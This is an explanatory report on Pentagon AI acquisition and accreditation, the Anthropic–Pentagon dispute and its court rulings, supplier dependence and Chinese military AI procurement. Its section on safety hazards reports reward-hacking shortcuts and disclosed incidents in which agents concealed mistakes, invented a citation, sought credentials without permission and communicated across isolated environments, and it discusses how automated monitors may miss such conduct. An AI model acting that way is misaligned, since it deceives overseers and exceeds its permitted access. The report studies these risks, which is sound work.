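The military buys models that companies built with the help of AI, and it can also automate its own work of adapting, testing and approving them. Buying is easier, because the Pentagon gets the company's improvements with each new model and doesn't need an automated laboratory of its own. But it has to install new models quickly. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month-old model is as far behind as a year-old model used to be.

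The 30-day rule in Hegseth's memorandum is fairly loose. It orders the Pentagon's AI office to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that "enables" the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It sets no penalty for missing the date.

The record so far suggests that 30 days is ambitious. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due in early July 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both models arrived on 31 August, and only for unclassified work. A first installation takes longer than an update, so the delay does not directly test the rule, but it does show how long even a popular product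 can take to reach the easiest network.

Under the rule, a company that spends an extra two months testing a model for military use also scores worse on a primary buying criterion than one that delivers at once. Because the 30 days start at public release, the rule does not cover models that a company keeps for itself. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. A military that always met the deadline could therefore still be using weaker AI than its suppliers' researchers.

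### Open Arsenal, Ender's Foundry and Enterprise Agents

Three of the Pace-Setting Projects concern the military's own development work. One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence (the study of foreign weapons and equipment) into weapons within hours. This is believable for software. If troops captured a drone that used a new radio frequency, AI agents could analyse the signal, write an update for the army's jammers, test it in simulation and pass it to an engineer for approval on the same day. A new missile would take longer because it would still need a factory, explosives and test firings.

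For Ender's Foundry, the simulation project, the memorandum mentions "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" without defining them. The phrase probably means that developers use simulations to improve a system, then use reports from operations to correct the simulations. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, describes a separate project with some of the same elements, a wargame tournament in which Marines and others play against an AI-controlled enemy with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Records of how people beat the AI would be useful for training its next version.

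Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for building office agents quickly and securely. Most office agents have little to do with developing AI. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon said it would use Google's agents to automate routine jobs, starting on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). But some of the Pentagon's office work is approving software, and an agent that helps with it can get a new model approved sooner.

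Agents also need data they can read without a person fetching and converting it. A companion memorandum therefore ordered that the War Data Platform offer standard, secure access for "agentic AI", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

The projects had to hold their first demonstrations by 9 July 2026. There seems to be no public account of results from Open Arsenal or Ender's Foundry, though secret work may well exist. Agent Network, a project for operations rather than development, started publicly in the summer, when the AI office began pairing combatant commands with technology companies (GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*).

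### Why the slowest step matters most

Suppose a new version of a military AI system takes ten months to develop. Coding, labelling, training and laboratory tests take eight months, and field tests and accreditation, the official approval to use it, take two. If AI makes the first eight months' work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 months, but field tests and accreditation still take two. The whole cycle falls to 2.8 months, making it about 3.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up most of the time.

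| Case | Development | Field tests and accreditation | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months | 1 |
| Development 10 times as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Development 100 times as fast | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Development 10 times as fast, tests and accreditation halved | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The cycle cannot become more than five times as fast while testing and accreditation still take two months, however good the AI gets. Cutting that time by one month shortens the cycle more than making development another ten times as fast.

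Two months is also optimistic. Courtney puts accreditation alone at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said it can take up to two years. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) found no official data on how long approvals take, so the Pentagon would have trouble showing that a reform worked. If the unautomated part takes six months, the same tenfold gain in development cuts a 14-month cycle to 6.8 months, only about twice as fast.

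### Shortening the rest

Some of the delay is unrelated to checking whether the software is safe. Carroll finds that new suppliers lose the most time before the formal review starts, partly because they cannot tell which official has the authority to approve their system or which security requirements matter most to that official. Publishing this information would save time at little risk.

Other delays come from repeated work. An approval covers a particular combination of people, procedures and software for a particular mission, so the same software usually needs a new approval elsewhere. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, it would start a new evaluation and would not have to look at the Air Force's evidence. For many systems, Carroll would make one service's approval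 count in all of them by default, with exceptions for nuclear command and other especially sensitive systems. One official's mistake would then spread to every service. A ship's turbine also works in different conditions from an aircraft engine, so the Navy would still need to run some tests.

AI can do some of the checking. The Pentagon is trying out agents that write compliance documents, according to GovCIO. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes a tool that reviewed the security of a food management system in about five minutes, with 89 percent accuracy. A human expert needs a week. An expert who checked the tool's results closely could catch its errors and still save days, but may stop checking closely after seeing many good reports. Missing a weakness in a weapon would be worse than missing one in a food management system.

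Carroll also proposes having AI systems attack military software continuously, to find security holes that a yearly checklist would miss. That seems better than automating the checklist, since it tests the software instead of the paperwork. But a system that collects the weaknesses of hundreds of programs would be a prime target for spies.

Field tests are the hardest part to shorten. A simulator can replace some of them, but an AI system may learn to exploit the simulator's quirks, such as sensors that never get muddy. The Pentagon can also test less, and it has already cut the staff of its independent test office. Delays can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems awaited approval. A small repair to a system already in use should therefore get faster approval than a new model that helps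 choose targets.

### Safety hazards of automated development

Training rewards a model for a high score. If the model can get that score without doing the job, training may teach it the shortcut, and more capable models are better at finding shortcuts. People who write the code and check the results themselves usually notice this. In an automated pipeline, one model may write the software, another may write the tests, and a third may grade the outcome. Models with similar training can miss the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the software works.

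Pentagon rules offer some protection because, as Courtney notes, they require the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. That protection is weaker if the same AI model generates synthetic data for both.

Leading companies have already seen agents misbehave during ordinary work. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in some of them models concealed mistakes, invented a citation, sought credentials without permission and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. On a secret network, such communication could carry information past the compartments that keep it from staff who aren't cleared to see it.

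Oversight also gets harder as the number of agents grows. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026. The company's automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Raj reports that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Anthropic can sample unflagged work to find out, but a defence agency would need reviewers with both technical skill and a security clearance, and such people are scarce.

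Outside checks have been useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's published case about the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. For the November assessment, METR saw much more of the evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative before publication. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic removed the details because they are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

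That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from every independent reviewer, and Anthropic did let METR see them. A military project would add classification to trade secrecy, so a reviewer would need permission from both the company and the government, and either could redact the findings afterwards.

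## Control and dependence between governments and AI suppliers

When an armed force runs a company's model on its own secret network, neither side fully controls the model. Four kinds of control matter once people use a system for real work. The table shows how they apply to Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model that the Pentagon adopted in March 2025 and began to phase out a year later, after a dispute with the company.

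| Kind of control | Question | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may use it? | The Pentagon chose its users, but Anthropic could decline to supply it |
| Purpose | What may they use it for? | Anthropic set limits by contract |
| Operation | Who can change it or switch it off? | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Learning | Who owns what people learn from its use? | Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions; rights in an adapted model depend on the contract |

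Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down its model Claude once it runs on a Pentagon system. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. A monitoring tool scores how risky each request looks, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Most of these details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

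The government did not dispute this evidence, so Zvi Mowshowitz's report that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries is probably wrong about these systems. A company in this position can set rules for how its model is used but cannot tell when somebody breaks them. Before handing over the model, however, the company can train it to refuse certain requests.

Ownership of what people learn is the least settled of the four. Under its standard terms, the Pentagon's rights to custom software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. For commercial software, the Pentagon usually accepts the same licence as other customers. Neither approach fits a model that a company trained at its own expense and an agency then fine-tuned on secret recordings. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), a guide for contractors' lawyers, calls the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring such rights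 "conflicted".

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic set looser rules for the Pentagon than for its commercial customers. By January 2026 these rules allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed the 2025 contract.

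In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum now requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

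Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency may be able to buy phone location records legally, and a model could use them to trace the movements of millions of people, which analysts could never do by hand.

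Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

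Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the company published principles listing three limits in its Pentagon contracts. The limits bar using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. It is odd that the Pentagon could accept these terms, because the first two look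 almost the same as Anthropic's.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits depend on different rules. The contract language that OpenAI published in February allows its AI to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxes its policy, this limit relaxes too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That criticism would be unfair if OpenAI's safety systems can reliably stop a forbidden use, but there seems to be no public test of them.

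### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March, in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
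| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

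Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation in April. It weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they treated building restrictions into Claude through training as a way to "manipulate" its design and operation. In their view, the law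 does not require a bad motive, and it made no difference that Anthropic could not access a deployed model.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms. Both incidents appear less serious in the California ruling. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

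Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list with sabotage. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

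The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, although they had nearly the same record. In the memo, Michael complains that Anthropic insisted on its terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that this was a contract dispute. Michael also complains of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. Which view is right depends on whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private.

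Both rulings can be in effect at once. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Contractors have to remove Claude only after a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

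### The arguments and the replies

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot depend on a tool that may stop working because of its supplier's rules. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Calling for an exception would be useless during a missile attack.

The worry would remain even without the phone call, because Anthropic can train its limits into the model. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Testing before deployment would catch many such failures but could miss one that appears only in a rare emergency.

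This is a good reason not to buy Claude for such a system. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right not to buy it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The worry also applies to other suppliers, since commercial models are generally trained to refuse some requests. The Pentagon's request that OpenAI supply a model with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that it knew this.

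Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its model fails and should be free not to sell it for those uses. An aircraft manufacturer that doubts its plane can land safely on ice will say so in the manual, even if the air force objects. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

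Unreliability is a stronger reason to limit the use of AI in weapons than in surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but better software could fix that. The company's main objection was that the surveillance could be legal and still wrong. That is a political judgement, and it raises the question of who should set the limits in a democracy. The reliability argument for limiting weapons also weakens as models become more reliable, so a limit based on it needs regular review.

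### Leaving Claude, using Mythos

Supplier lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier once an organisation's staff, software and security approvals depend on its product. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Vincent reported that about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved by 10 September, and that Michael expected it to move by the end of the month. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did. Even with direct orders from Hegseth, the switch took more than six months.

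Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. He said users of the Maven system, which had switched months earlier, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael has an interest in saying so, and the comparison may have involved an older Claude model.

At the same time, other parts of the government were adopting a new Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security holes in software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. In August Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. Public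 sources do not show how widely the NSA uses it now.

*Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is now available to American public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud. Its appeal is the time and staff it could save. The article also cites the defence contractor Booz Allen, which says one analyst with an early version of Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Each public-sector team must first pass Anthropic's own verification programme, so in this case the company controls access even when the customer is a government.

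The NSA's interest is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic might sabotage its models, and fits better with the narrower worry about refusals. If Mythos refuses to examine some code, an analyst loses an hour, but a refusal in a missile-defence system could lead to deaths.

### The government's answers in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of June 2026 responds to the dispute but does not name Anthropic as the target of any clause. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately, and Nguyen sees dependence on suppliers behind it. One answer to that dependence is to bring in several rival suppliers quickly, so that none becomes a choke point.

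The no-disable rule requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on. Based on the California court's findings, Claude Gov already met this standard once it was deployed.

OpenAI's arrangement may fit the rule less well because it includes OpenAI's own safety systems, and a filter that blocks a request arguably prevents use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), an official summary, refers to changes "without prior approval", so the Pentagon could perhaps approve such a filter in advance. An approved filter could still block a lawful request at a bad moment.

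The rule does little about refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery, unless government testers find them. It also does not require a company to supply its next model. If a supplier stops working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon keeps a working model, but that model falls further behind newer models every month.

The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. According to Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, the rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year but must report them to two senior White House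 advisers, as Small Wars Journal notes.

The phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague. It would clearly cover a company that secretly degraded a model twice, but it might also cover one that turned down the same clause in three negotiations. Terminating a contract hurts the government more when there are fewer good suppliers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

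The threat may also matter little to the largest companies. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion since its exclusion. The wider measures were a greater threat, and Anthropic told the California court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars because defence contractors and other customers might also leave.

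### Do more suppliers make the Pentagon less dependent?

The answer depends on what the suppliers share. Suppose that each year the Pentagon has a 10 percent chance of losing any given model, through a quarrel or a company's failure, and a 5 percent chance of losing any given secret cloud that runs the models. Suppose also that these events are independent and that every cloud can run every model. The chance of losing everything at some point in the year, counting any overlap as a total loss, is then roughly as follows.

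| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| One model on one cloud | 14.5% |
| Three models on one cloud | 5.1% |
| Six models on one cloud | 5.0% |
| Three models on two clouds | 0.35% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, going from one model to three removes most of the risk that comes from the model companies. Adding three more makes almost no difference, because most of the remaining risk comes from the cloud. Adding a second cloud cuts the remaining risk to about a fifteenth.

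The eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May 2026 are not eight independent options. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run large clouds, and other developers' models may run on one of them. The Pentagon does not seem to publish which models run on which secret cloud, so outsiders cannot calculate the risk of suppliers sharing a cloud. Naming a second supplier in a contract offers protection only if that supplier's model has already passed its security tests and there are enough approved chips to run it.

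If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the effects on the Pentagon would be gradual, because the chips already installed would keep working. The Pentagon would have trouble adding computing power and replacing broken parts, and at the same time so would all its suppliers that rely on Nvidia. Google's own chips offer a partial alternative, but moving to them would make the Pentagon more dependent on Google.

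Extra suppliers are most useful when one company refuses a particular use, as Anthropic did, but they help only if they will allow that use. OpenAI's published limits largely cover the same uses as Anthropic's, and if every leading developer adopted such limits firmly, adding more suppliers would not help.

Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because the developer cannot take back the weights once the Pentagon has a copy. Engineers with clearances can also retrain the model to remove unwanted refusals. The Pentagon still needs a cloud or its own chips to run the model, and staff who can maintain it. It also depends on somebody to publish a better model later.

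### Government access before release

The government has also gained influence over unreleased AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the NSA decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". It also sets up a voluntary review of these models before release, so that developers can fix any flaws in time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government can have access for up to 30 days before release.

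Nguyen and Horowitz point out that a civilian standards body handled voluntary testing under President Joe Biden. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than that body does, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds security holes.

The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that they amount to licensing in practice.

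A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalises those that don't. The June order does neither, so its review is formally voluntary. But now that the Commerce Department has taken two models off the market for 19 days, developers have a strong reason to submit their next models for review and wait until officials are satisfied.

Export controls, however, are a separate power, and the government used them against models already on sale. Developers can still legally release a model without submitting it. One forced withdrawal and one limited release are too few to show that a settled system exists. The argument would be much stronger if companies routinely delayed releases until the NSA had finished reviewing them.

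The arrangement is in one respect worse for developers than a formal licence, which normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot easily show that it has met them, and officials can use that uncertainty to bargain over other things, including military terms of use. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

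Early access could let security tests start a month sooner, which could help the Pentagon meet its target of deploying new models within 30 days of release. But the review and the target might not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

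## How China and other states obtain compute and data

American AI companies can argue with the Pentagon over its terms, and Anthropic has taken it to court. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), work with companies that answer to a one-party state and have far fewer advanced chips than American companies do. Most other states have few advanced chips and no leading AI company, so they have to decide which foreign suppliers to depend on.

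### Military-civil fusion on paper

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of having civilian companies and universities serve military development. It grew out of a policy with the opposite emphasis, under which Deng Xiaoping in 1978 encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy.

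In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) write that the policy is meant to give the PLA easier access to civilian technology and to expose the historically inefficient state-owned arms makers to competition. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but the goals seem to be the same.

The PLA's contracts are better evidence than China's military-civil fusion policy of how much the PLA buys from civilian suppliers, because the policy does not prove that the two sectors have fused.

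### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's output by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones and virtual-reality training as well as language models.

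The notices name 1,560 winners. The study focuses on the 338 that won at least two contracts and groups them by what they disclose about their ownership. Numbers marked "about" in the table are derived from the study's other figures.

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
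| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Firms that report no state ownership won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Among state-owned companies, China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars, won the most contracts, with 90. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

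The "no state ownership" category can also include firms with state backing, because it relies on what firms say about themselves. One example is Sichuan Tengden. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments later made large investments in it. Tengden sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's missile force, in one of the first known cases of a complete military system coming from outside the state-owned arms makers.

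The study cannot show whether military-civil fusion caused any of this, because no comparable count exists from before the reforms and China's whole technology sector was booming when most of the newer firms started. The sample also leaves out secret contracts. The contracts with a published price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

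There seems to be no newer public count of awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for proposals, but they come from the same two years. These requests show what the PLA wanted, which it may not have received. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines.

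Most of the procurement requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was paying for experiments. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for military use. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

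### Defence universities and ordinary ones

The universities closest to the PLA are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry oversees. They won 114 of the contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 of them, including one worth nearly $700,000 for designing and verifying an algorithm. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, won another 92.

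Civilian universities also did military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of defence links had rated it "low risk". McFaul and colleagues say these contracts have clear military applications, whereas much of the Pentagon's money for American campuses pays for basic research that academics can publish.

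Foreign universities have trouble telling which Chinese partners do military work. After a congressional report in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. McFaul and colleagues warn that a blanket ban on such partnerships could harm American science. A university could instead check whether the laboratory it plans to work with does military work, though this would not reveal secret contracts.

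### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA can use many of China's best commercial models without the developers' help because they are open-weight. In November 2026, two US House committees published military purchasing records that name these models. The examples below come from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, for a military office network. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to write software and build agents using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, run on an internal network with no internet connection. A notice in July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems. The committees did not identify a real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

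A tender can name a model whose developer never agreed to supply it, because the PLA can run models such as Alibaba's Qwen without paying the developer or signing an agreement with it. The American company Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

Zhipu may have closer ties. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not describe what was discussed. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to present the visits as suspicious.

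Running one copy of these models takes few chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. That could be enough for a small office, but a whole army would need thousands of servers.

### Making up for missing combat data

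The PLA lacks recent combat data, and simulation is one substitute. Several of the contracts are for simulated drones and targets. But a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, which is a serious weakness in training for a real war.

The PLA also wants to collect more public data. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software that gathers news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. Other requests were for systems that support commanders' decisions, which the PLA hopes will compensate for perceived weaknesses among its officers. Without combat records, the PLA will find it hard to judge the systems' advice.

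American models are another source of training data. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained models on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation can improve a model's reasoning or coding, but it cannot supply data that the American models were not trained on, such as recordings of American submarines.

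China has more data from surveillance at home. The speech-recognition company iFlytek helped build a system that recognises voices on a mass scale, and a firm with close ties to iFlytek won 20 of the PLA's AI contracts. The PLA has also asked for software that recognises people by their faces and the way they walk. Such data is useful for guarding a base but much less useful for fighting a naval war.

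### State computing networks

China's government has tried to organise computing power nationally. Its "East Data, West Computing" plan, launched in 2022, divides computing work among eight regional hubs and uses data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Local governments joined in eagerly, but in March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was idle. Many sites were too far from customers to respond quickly or had been planned for training when demand was moving to inference.

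The PLA's National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers, which civilian scientists also use. There seems to be no public record of how much computing time the PLA gets at the regional hubs. The Chinese government could presumably give the PLA priority there more easily than Washington could get the US military priority on a private cloud, but priority would help less if the hubs lack good chips.

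### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes three ways Chinese companies could still get computing power from such chips: renting them in a foreign data centre, having them diverted through a third country, or designing their own and having a foreign factory make them. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts all three.

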